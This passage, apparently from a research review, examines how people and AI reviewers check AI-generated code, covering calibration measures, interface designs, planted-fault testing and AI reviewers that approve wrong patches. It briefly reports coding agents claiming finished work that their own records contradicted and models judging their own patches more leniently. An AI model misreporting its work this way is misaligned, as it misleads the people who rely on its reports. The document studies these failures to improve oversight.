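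These developers knew that someone was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual. The sessions also didn't measure how often people accepted wrong code, so they are more useful for showing why people accept code they haven't checked. One developer doubted the AI's output but kept it because he didn't want to waste the money he had paid for it. A reminder that AI makes mistakes wouldn't have helped him, since he already distrusted the code. A survey respondent trusted the AI too much and merged a change after skimming it, because the AI's summary of the edge cases sounded so confident.

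People's confidence in their own checking doesn't show how well they check. Among the scientists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues, less experienced programmers trusted the AI tool more than themselves, while experienced ones did the opposite. Yet both groups described checking the code in much the same ways. A manager who wants to know whether reviewers catch faults should therefore test them rather than ask them.

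### Rejecting sound code because of its author

Relying too little on AI code gets less attention, partly because a wrong change can cause an outage, while a rejected good change just disappears. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, looked for a bias against AI among 111 master's students and 14 professionals. They analysed the answers of 93 participants after removing those who withheld consent or failed attention checks.

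Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, with two patches for each, and chose the better patch. Two different language models had written the patches, and all of them had passed the relevant tests and a manual check by the researchers. After each choice, the researchers falsely said that a person had written one of the two patches and let the participant choose again. They said this about the chosen patch half of the time and about the other patch the rest of the time. Because the code stayed the same, a tendency to move towards the supposedly human patch would suggest that the label had an effect.

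Some participants switched to the patch they thought a person had written, and a few gave that as their reason. Most paid no attention to who had written the patches.

This shows a preference for human authors, but not quite under-reliance as defined in the two-by-two table. Both patches worked, so switching did little harm, and participants chose between two patches instead of accepting or rejecting a single change. Asking them to reconsider right after revealing the author may also have suggested that the author should matter. In a real review, the same preference could lead someone to choose a worse patch or spend a day rewriting a good one.

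Other evidence on bias against AI-generated code is mixed. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label said a machine had written them, though the machine was an older repair tool, not a language model. Singh and colleagues found no such difference with ten times as many people. Some reviewers are clearly biased, but the average effect may be small.

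Reviewers also reject sound code from people. In METR's study of AI-written patches, maintainers who didn't know who wrote each patch accepted 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. A team should check how often its reviewers reject sound human-written changes of similar size and difficulty before concluding that they are prejudiced against AI.

Under-reliance can cost more than over-reliance when the stakes are low. The reviewer in the table accepted 8 wrong changes and rejected 8 correct ones. If a wrong change to an internal script costs $200 and redoing a correct one takes $300 of an engineer's time, the wrong changes cost $1,600 and the unnecessary rejections cost $2,400. For billing code, where a fault could cost $10,000, the wrong changes would cost $80,000, far more than the rejections. A team should therefore tolerate more rejections of correct code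 where a fault would be expensive.

### Judging the code before seeing the AI's view

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers examine the code themselves before they see an AI's review. In principle, this could bring the result closer to the 71% that a person and GPT-4 would find if they worked independently. But the experiment didn't test this order, so they inferred the recommendation from how people behaved when they saw the AI's review at the start.

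More direct evidence comes from other fields. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments with AI decision aids in which people overrelied on the AI less often when they had to work on the problem before seeing its answer, but this took more effort.

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants attempted a programming problem alone, then received an AI-generated solution they could use to improve their own. Everyone worked in this order, so the experiment can't show whether attempting the problem first helped. For both experienced and inexperienced developers, how closely their final code resembled the AI's depended on whether the AI's code contained comments. This suggests that an initial attempt doesn't protect people from superficial influences.

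Seeing other people's comments early can also help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment with 85 participants in which existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Reviewers should therefore still read the AI's comments after writing their own, and then return to the code.

A reviewer can form an independent view of a pull request without writing a rival solution, by reading the original request and listing what could go wrong before opening the code or the agent's summary. For the change that retries failed payments, the list should include a payment that succeeds but whose confirmation gets lost. The reviewer then looks for that case in the code and the tests, even if the agent's summary doesn't mention it. This takes a few minutes, so it is practical for any change that already needs careful human review.

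A team that uses an AI reviewer can test whether its human reviewers should see the AI's comments before or after writing their own. It could hide the AI's comments on a random half of its pull requests until the human reviewer has submitted theirs, then compare the number of serious defects found and the time spent in each half.

### Planting defects and giving feedback

Reviewers have few chances to learn from their mistakes, since a fault they miss may not appear for months, and someone else may fix it. A team can shorten this delay by planting known faults in some changes and telling reviewers right after they decide whether they caught the faults. Airports use a similar method, in which software adds fake weapons to some X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them.

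Planting faults may become more useful as agents improve. In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of code, reviewers will get worse at finding faults as faults become less common, and planted faults would keep them in practice.

Researchers have planted defects in code mainly to measure reviewers' performance. Tufano and colleagues did this but didn't test whether feedback made anyone better at reviewing. Their results show that planted defects can be hard enough to find for such a test. Developers found every planted issue in only 12 of 48 reviews when they didn't have the complete review to help them, although the programs were at most 528 lines long.

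Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. For example, reviewers might find 12 of 20 planted faults (60%) and 6 real faults in the same code. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the code had about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 real faults, so about 4 remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are more obvious than the real ones.

A handful of planted faults is too few to rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who misses 4 out of 10 could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% (95% confidence interval). Combining the whole team's results gives a much better estimate of the team's overall miss rate.

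The test should also include changes the team knows are sound, such as old ones that have run for a year without trouble. Otherwise reviewers could score better by rejecting more of everything, like the reviewer given the stern warning. Some planted faults will get past the reviewer, so the gate has to automatically block those changes from merging.

### Rotating reviewers

Airport screeners usually move to another task after about 20 minutes at the X-ray screen, because it is hard to keep watching for something that rarely appears. A software team could limit the length of each review session, alternate reviewing with writing code, or change who reviews a particular agent's work. Changing reviewers might help break the habit of skipping review that Willison worries about.

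The argument for rotating reviewers comes mostly from monitoring jobs outside software. The closest evidence from code review is about attention, such as the experiment in which people were more likely to find a bug in a file they inspected early. That supports shorter sessions and smaller changes, but it doesn't show that replacing one reviewer with another would help.

Changing reviewers also has a bigger drawback in code review than in airport screening, because a code reviewer often needs to know how the rest of the system works, while an X-ray screener can judge each suitcase on its own. For payments or access rules, it is probably better to keep the engineer who knows the code and rotate the second reviewer. Two people reviewing the same change can also read its files in opposite orders.

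## What the interface should show the reviewer

Most review tools show a diff, a view of the files that marks the added and removed lines. A diff shows what changed but not which lines are likely to be wrong, so a reviewer who can't read everything closely has to guess where to look. An interface could add four kinds of information, illustrated here with the change that retries failed payments:

| Information | Example | Main weakness |
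|---|---|---|
| How sure the model is | The agent gives the change an 85% chance of being correct | The number may be much too high |
| Where the code came from | An agent wrote these 40 lines from this prompt | Doesn't show whether the code is right |
| What the agent assumed and did | It assumed the payment provider ignores repeated requests | The agent may leave out an assumption |
| What something other than the agent has checked | The CI server ran all the tests, and none of them covers a lost confirmation | Covers only what the check covers |

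Agents' summaries often mix descriptions of the change, test results and judgments about safety, as in "fixed the retry logic, all tests pass, safe to merge". In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the builders sometimes claimed to have finished work when their own records contradicted this. The interface should therefore take test results directly from the CI server and show them separately from the agent's account.

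### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the changes to which it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts the changes into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

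ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |*a*<sub>b</sub> − *c*<sub>b</sub>|

Here *N* is the total number of changes, *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number in group *b*, *a*<sub>b</sub> is the share of them that are correct, and *c*<sub>b</sub> is their average confidence. Suppose an agent rates 100 of its own changes:

| Confidence | Changes | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
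| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10 points | 1 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points | 1 |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 15 points | 3 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 points | 4 |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points | 8 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 17 percentage points, or 0.17. The agent is overconfident in every group.

Confidence scores with a low ECE can still be useless to a reviewer. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a model that always gives its average success rate is perfectly calibrated. If this agent gave every change its average of 60%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the reviewer decide which changes to read first.

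Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct change gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The agent in the table scores 0.61, so its confidence helps only a little. A reviewer who read only the 60 changes rated below 90% would see 28 of the 40 wrong ones and leave 12 unread, while one who picked 60 changes at random would see 24 wrong ones on average.

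### How overconfident coding agents are

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A separate session of the same model then inspected each patch, which it could not run, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
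| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Some of this gap may come from the benchmark, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If the tests had wrongly rejected a good patch on every broken task, the true success rates would be about 30 points higher. That would nearly close the gap for GPT and Claude but leave 25 points for Gemini. However, some of the broken tests are too lenient and accept bad patches. Faulty tests also can't easily explain why the estimates were so similar for passing and failing patches.

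Asking the session to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch is correct reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at roughly twice the cost. In one case, a patch that failed had added a field to the list of data that a library website fetches. The ordinary session gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The session that looked for bugs found that another function would drop the field before the site could show it, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

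For GPT, the bug hunt lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates calibrated them far better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, but this kind of correction doesn't change how the patches are ranked. GPT's corrected estimates would be right on average but still nearly useless for deciding which patches to read.

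Several newer versions of these models have since come out, but the closest evidence on them is about answering questions rather than writing code. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 routinely gave confidence ratings of 90% to 100% but were right far less often.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether it succeeded than its output. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested several ways of predicting whether a small open model had completed database tasks. A method based on the model's internal representations had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for one based on the probabilities of its output. The output-based method had the lower ECE (0.018 against 0.055), so a team that chose by ECE alone would have picked the method that was worse at telling successes from failures. Reading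 internal representations requires access that companies with closed models may not give.

Even a good confidence score may not cover security. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most research on confidence has looked at whether code works. Code that works can still expose every customer's orders.

### Highlighting uncertain code

A tool could highlight the uncertain parts of a change, since a score for the whole change doesn't help the reviewer find the mistake. Language models write code in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each one. The simplest method is to highlight the tokens with low probabilities.

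*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting low-probability tokens with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably need to edit. Thirty programmers each did three short tasks with faulty code from OpenAI's Codex: one without highlights, one with the first kind of highlighting, and one with the second.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
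|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People were clearly faster when the interface highlighted likely edits than when it highlighted low-probability tokens. The speed advantage over no highlights was borderline, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

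Low probability is a poor sign of error because there are often several right ways to continue. For example, a variable can have many good names, so the model gives each one a low probability. In one task, the low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as `if` and `return`, while the likely-edit highlight marked the one character that needed to be deleted, a stray 0.

The same task shows a danger of good highlights. Deleting the 0 made every test pass but left an edge case wrong. About as many people missed the edge case with the likely-edit highlights (3 of 9) as without highlights (2 of 11), but those with the highlights submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average instead of 7.5. They may have assumed the unhighlighted code was fine, as developers in the GPT-4 review experiment seemed to do with lines that had no comments, but five people are too few to tell.

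The likely-edit highlights were also about as good as they can be, because they came from watching other programmers correct the same code. A real tool has to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tested how well software can do this. They collected programs by GPT-4o and a smaller model and looked for the smallest fix for each program that failed its tests. They found fixes for 61% of the failing programs, left out the rest, and tried to predict which lines the fixes would change. Their skill score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for giving every line the average chance of being changed, and negative for anything worse than that.

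For GPT-4o's code, token probabilities scored −0.34, while a small classifier trained on other corrected programs scored 0.17. But the classifier scored 0.06 when Gros and Devanbu trained it only on short, self-contained problems and tested it on functions from real GitHub projects. A team that buys a highlighting tool should therefore test it on past bugs from its own code before relying on it.

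### Showing what the code does when it runs

An interface can also help reviewers check the code themselves. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor that runs each AI suggestion immediately and shows the value of every variable beside the line that sets it. They compared it with an ordinary editor, where people had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see. Of the 17 participants, 15 were students.

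One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the five AI suggestions handled ties correctly, but three people with the ordinary editor accepted one. In the other task, two of the five suggestions were correct, but three people with the ordinary editor ran out of time before working out which to use. Nobody with live values failed in either way.

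The difference wasn't statistically significant for either task alone. One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people with the ordinary editor failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with live values. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time, though the researchers hadn't planned to combine the tasks.

Five of the eight people with live values spotted the tie problem because they could see two pairs with the same count. They could see this only because the example text contained a tie. Live values show what happens on the chosen input, so someone still has to think of the edge case. Ferdowsi and colleagues also used only small, self-contained programs. For a payment service, a reviewer would need a simulated provider to watch a confirmation get lost.

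### Labelling code as AI-generated

Some companies require developers to label AI-generated code, partly so that reviewers will take more care. In the eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, the 32 practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at passages labelled as AI-generated than others spent on the same passages without the label. The largest increase was about 15 seconds, on 25 lines of fairly complex code. The label made almost no difference for very short passages.

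The researchers measured thoroughness by how far readers' eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest close reading. The label didn't change the length of the jumps. But someone who reads the same lines twice might understand the code better without making shorter jumps. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score who found them, so nobody knows whether the extra time was useful.

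The label also included the prompt, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some compared the code with the prompt to see whether the AI had done what the developer asked, and others read the prompt first to understand what the code was for. This suggests that a label is more useful if it links to the original request.

A label could also do harm by making reviewers think less of the author. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this with 447 Microsoft engineers in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, randomly labeled as written with or without AI and by a junior or a very senior engineer.

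Reviewers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior engineer had written it. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author. If a review tool is meant to produce fair judgements, the case for hiding job titles is stronger than the case for hiding AI use.

This result may not hold everywhere. Nearly all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, but Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, and only those reviewers, gave lower competence ratings to engineers who used it. The Microsoft label described a person who had used AI, not an agent working alone. It was also part of a short text message that some reviewers may have missed. The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions to accept or reject code, although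 Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of labels on those decisions either.

### Why fluent explanations can mislead

An explanation of a change saves the reviewer time, but it can make wrong code as convincing as right code. If an agent misreads a request, its explanation will usually contain the same misreading and match the code, so a reviewer who only compares the two will find nothing wrong. Reviewers may also be tempted to stop at a clear explanation, because reading it is much less work than tracing the code.

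*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites research outside programming in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, correct or incorrect. Showing sources, by contrast, could help people judge when to rely on the AI.

There is less evidence for code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, an experiment with 173 programmers, found that comments affected how closely people's final code resembled the AI's, but this doesn't show whether comments make people accept mistakes. The live-programming experiment includes one clear case, in which a participant chose a suggestion partly because its opening comment said that the code resolved ties alphabetically, when it did not.

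AI reviewers may have the same weakness. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a session with the request and the codebase but no patch estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact setting name that the model might not know. A session that saw the finished patch estimated 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

Explanations can still be useful if they make mistakes easier to find. An explanation such as "Retries are safe because the provider ignores duplicates" relies on the reviewer believing the agent. It would be more useful for the agent to write "The retry sends the original request number on line 31, and no test covers a lost confirmation," because the reviewer could then check that line and add the missing test.

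### Showing assumptions and evidence

Agents make many small decisions that don't appear in the diff. Several tools now have a plan mode, in which the agent describes what it intends to do and waits for approval. In principle, this lets a developer correct a wrong assumption before it turns into code.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about these plans. Six skimmed them, limited their time on them or let them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". Another described a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

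The researchers then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria separately, so that a developer can challenge each one. In a test with 16 developers, people using the tool focused more of their corrections on what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer on how the plan was presented. They also took longer and felt more ready to accept the agent's work, though being more ready to accept it is an improvement only if the plans were right.

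Reviewers may skim a long list of assumptions. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes how a team at Salesforce shortened the list. Agents had been asking engineers whether a component existed or which command ran the tests. The team told them to look up anything they could find in the codebase, cite the evidence, and ask a person only about real choices. On one feature, the only question left was whether disconnecting a text field from its data source should clear the whole field or keep the fixed part of the text.

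The team also made a table linking every requirement to the code and the test that support it. A reviewer can use the table to spot a requirement without a test, which a summary such as "all tests pass" would not reveal. Complete rows still need checking, since the code and the test may reflect the same misunderstanding. Pandey's account comes from the company itself and covers only two pieces of work.

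### The JetBrains and Lund design

*Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), from the programming tools company JetBrains, proposes an interface that combines many of these ideas. JetBrains, which developed it with Lund University, argues that a language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, even if the login code was easy to write and the database change was difficult, so reviewers feel they have to read everything equally closely.

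The full study is by Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*. In a workshop, 17 practitioners listed their problems with reviewing large AI-generated changes and voted on which were dangerous. Problems of trust got 12 of the 17 votes. Seven of the participants later sketched solutions, which the researchers turned into a design with three levels:

- The overview shows how the change fits into the whole system, with diagrams and a guided explanation.
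- The file level marks files and lines as riskier if developers have rarely changed them before. An AI judge adds red, yellow and green lights for possible bugs and security problems. This level also shows the limits on what the agent may do.
- The snippet level splits the change into chunks, the smallest groups of edits that can go in together without breaking the program or its tests. Each chunk links to the relevant part of the prompt and the agent's reasoning.

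The researchers showed professionals a video of a prototype and asked for their opinions. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses that appeared to be AI-generated, leaving 43. On a scale from 1 to 5, the overview scored 3.5, the file level 3.7 and the snippet level 3.9. Of the respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce the overall effort of review, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether code was trustworthy. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable.

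Splitting a change into chunks is the most convincing part, because it makes each decision smaller without requiring the reviewer to trust a prediction. The risk marks are weaker, because code that rarely changes may be delicate or just unimportant, and a payment function that developers edit every week can still charge customers twice. A team could improve the marks by adding its own list of critical files.

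The coloured lights need the most caution. They come from another language model, and Heander and colleagues say the interface should present them as probabilities, not verdicts. A wrong green light is worse than a wrong red one because it could lead the reviewer to skip a line that needed checking, while a wrong red light only wastes a few minutes.

### What still needs testing

Nobody in the JetBrains and Lund study reviewed code with the tool, so the study can't show whether the tool would help people catch more faults. People did work with code in the experiments on highlights and live values, but the programs were short and the models were from 2022. A convincing test would ask professionals to review changes that a current agent made across several files, some with planted faults, and would randomly vary what the interface shows. Some of the faults should be in code marked green, where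 an otherwise helpful interface is most likely to do harm.

A team can check an agent's confidence scores by recording them for a few months and comparing them with which changes later needed fixing. This takes a fair number of changes, because small samples give imprecise results. If 80% of 40 changes with similar scores turn out to be correct, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Until a team has that record, it is safer to leave the scores out of the interface and show which checks have run, which requirements no test covers and which assumptions nobody has confirmed.

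## AI reviewers and approval without a human

An AI reviewer that only comments on code can be useful even if it misses half the bugs, because a person still decides whether to merge the change. Some teams now let the AI reviewer make that decision. If it misses a bug, the bug can reach users without a person having read the code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents were the only recorded reviewers of 58.8% of the agent-written pull requests that got any review. Maintainers may have read some of these pull requests without commenting.

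### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had already confirmed and fixed. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the rest people found it only afterwards.

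The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it. They gave an agent the codebase from that time, along with the change and its description, but didn't tell it there was a bug. The agent ranked its comments by severity, and three language models judged whether any of the top five described the known bug.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the open-source bugs at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. On the private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. About a fifth of the gap arose because only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones.

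The researchers also estimated how features of a change or bug affected the odds of finding it, holding the other features they measured constant:

| Feature | Odds of finding the bug, compared with otherwise |
|---|---|
| Bug visible in the changed lines | 2.6 times |
| Serious bug | 1.9 times |
| More kinds of change in one pull request, such as code, tests and settings | 0.80 times |
| Larger change (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 times |
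| Pull request that fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 times |
| Bug that makes the software harder to use, instead of one that makes it work incorrectly | 0.45 times |

Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in only 8% of their steps. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said what the code was meant to do. A confident description can therefore mislead AI reviewers as well as people.

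A team can't tell from the 71.9% score how far to trust an approval. Every task contains a bug, and false alarms don't lower the score, so an agent could score well and still reject a lot of sound code.

### How often AI reviewers approve wrong patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models approve or reject the same 90 patches, which agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to the stronger SWE-ABS tests and the researchers' own checks. The models could read the codebase and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

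| Model and effort | Wrong patches approved | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

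The AI reviewers approved at least 45% of the wrong patches in every setting. More effort helped, but for Opus nearly all the improvement came from raising it from low to medium. The researchers registered their plan in advance only for Opus, so the results for the other two models are more tentative.

In 111 of the 290 cases where the AI reviewer approved a wrong patch, its comments described the defect. A team that relies on an AI reviewer to approve changes should therefore send a change to a person if the AI approves it but mentions that something doesn't work.

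Some of the approvals may have been right. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the behaviour was required for 6 of the 55 wrong patches and not required for 32. Another 14 were unclear, and 3 had no failing test. At high effort, Opus had approved 1 of the 6 patches where the behaviour was required and 17 of the 32 where it wasn't. Excluding the 32 patches where it wasn't required, Opus approved 8 of 23, or 35%. That is lower than the 45% for all 55 patches, but still high if no human reviews the code. No person checked the judgements about what the issues required, and the model that made them was one of those under test.

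The first author, Zax Shen, develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI reviewer check code before it goes any further. Shen's interest in the tool is unlikely to explain the finding that no setting is a strong gate, since that finding doesn't help promote such a product.

### How many approved patches are still wrong

The number of wrong patches that get through depends on how many arrive as well as on the reviewer. Shen and colleagues use 16.7%, the share of agents' passing Django patches that the stronger tests reject. If Opus reviewed 1,000 such patches at high effort, the expected result would be:

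| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 785 | 48 | 833 |
| Wrong | 76 | 91 | 167 |
| Total | 861 | 139 | 1,000 |

Of the 861 approved patches, 76 are wrong, or 8.8%. The general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is

share of approved patches that are wrong = *w* × *m* / (*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *f*))

where *w* is the share of arriving patches that are wrong, *m* is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer approves, and *f* is the share of correct patches that it rejects.

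At high effort, the AI reviewer reduces the share of wrong patches from 16.7% of those submitted to 8.8% of those it approves. At low effort, 12.5% of approved patches would be wrong. If half of the submitted patches were wrong, 32.5% of those approved at high effort would still be wrong. Approval is therefore weaker evidence that a patch is correct when the patch comes from a less reliable agent.

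If the 32 disputed patches are correct, only about 70 of the 1,000 arriving patches would be wrong, and about 24 of those would be among the 861 approved, or 2.8%. About 93 of the 139 rejected patches would be correct, compared with 48 in the table. Fewer faults would get through, but false alarms would be the bigger problem.

### Adding a second AI reviewer

A team could require two AI reviewers to approve each change. Suppose that each misses half of all defects. Out of 100 defects, the first reviewer misses 50. If the second misses half of those, 25 remain. This assumes that the second reviewer is as good at finding the defects the first one missed as it is at finding any others. The general rule is

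share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the second reviewer misses 40 of the 50 defects, those 40 remain. If it misses the same 50 as the first, they all remain, so the second review was a waste of money.

In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort approved 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort approved 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have approved about 13 of the patches, but both approved 21. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped only 5 of the 26 wrong patches that Opus approved. Some of this overlap may come from the disputed labels, since two reviewers who rightly approve a sound patch that was mislabeled as wrong would both appear to have missed a defect.

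AI reviewers also tend to do worse on the bugs that people miss. In CRBugBench, the best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The agent is still a valuable addition to human review, because it found most of the bugs people had missed.

In the best-known experiment on shared mistakes, from 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million random tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

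Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A team whose AI reviewers keep missing the same fault may therefore benefit more from clarifying the specification than from adding a third reviewer. Still, having three programs vote on each answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests.

### When one model writes and reviews

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. For 84% of them, at least one reviewer was the same product that had written the code, though one product can run several models.

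A developer in a survey by Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, worried that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that models from the same family share much of their training, and that a reviewer that sees only the code has nothing independent to compare it with.

Suppose that half of 100 defects are slips and half come from misreading the request. A reviewer based on the same model might catch 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings, because it tends to read the request the same way. One review would miss 10 slips and 45 misreadings, or 55 defects. A second review by the same model would still leave 2 slips and about 40 misreadings, or about 42 defects. If its misses were independent of the first review's, it would again miss 55% and leave about 30. These figures are invented,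 but they show why repeating a review removes slips much better than misreadings. A person who knows what the request meant is more likely to catch the misreadings that remain.

In experiments, the reviewer's ability often matters more than whether it is a different model. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 competition problems, then review and correct them without running the code:

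| | Correct before review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Written by GPT | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse, fixing 3 and breaking 13, whereas Claude fixed 3 of its own and broke 3. Because the reviewers rewrote the code, a weaker one could do more harm than if it had only approved or rejected solutions. Still, adding a different model as a reviewer may not help.

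In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a review by the model that wrote the material and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Yang and colleagues found no advantage from mixing models. Three reviews together found about 60% of the bugs, whether the reviews came from one model or three.

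A model may also review code more leniently when it recognises the code as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no detectable reluctance among models to accept good corrections to their own drafts, but it tested responses to writing instructions, not code. Having the model review the code in a fresh session, without telling it who wrote the code, is an easy precaution.

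Having a model review its own code can be useful if the model is asked a new question. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models code that the models themselves had written and that contained proven vulnerabilities, and asked them to look for security problems. The models recognised 70 of 89 cases as vulnerable. The test doesn't show how often they would raise a false alarm, because all of the code was vulnerable, but it suggests that developers could benefit from asking an AI reviewer specific questions as well as making a general request to check the code.

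### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta (2022) wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". By May 2026, the company had a system called RADAR that could approve and merge some changes without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues explain how RADAR works.

RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible, which depends on who or what produced it:

| Source | What the source must show first | Checks on each change |
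|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that makes the same edit in many places | Engineers have approved the rule | No risk score or AI review |
| Language model that makes similar edits in many places | Engineers have approved the setup | Risk score and AI review |
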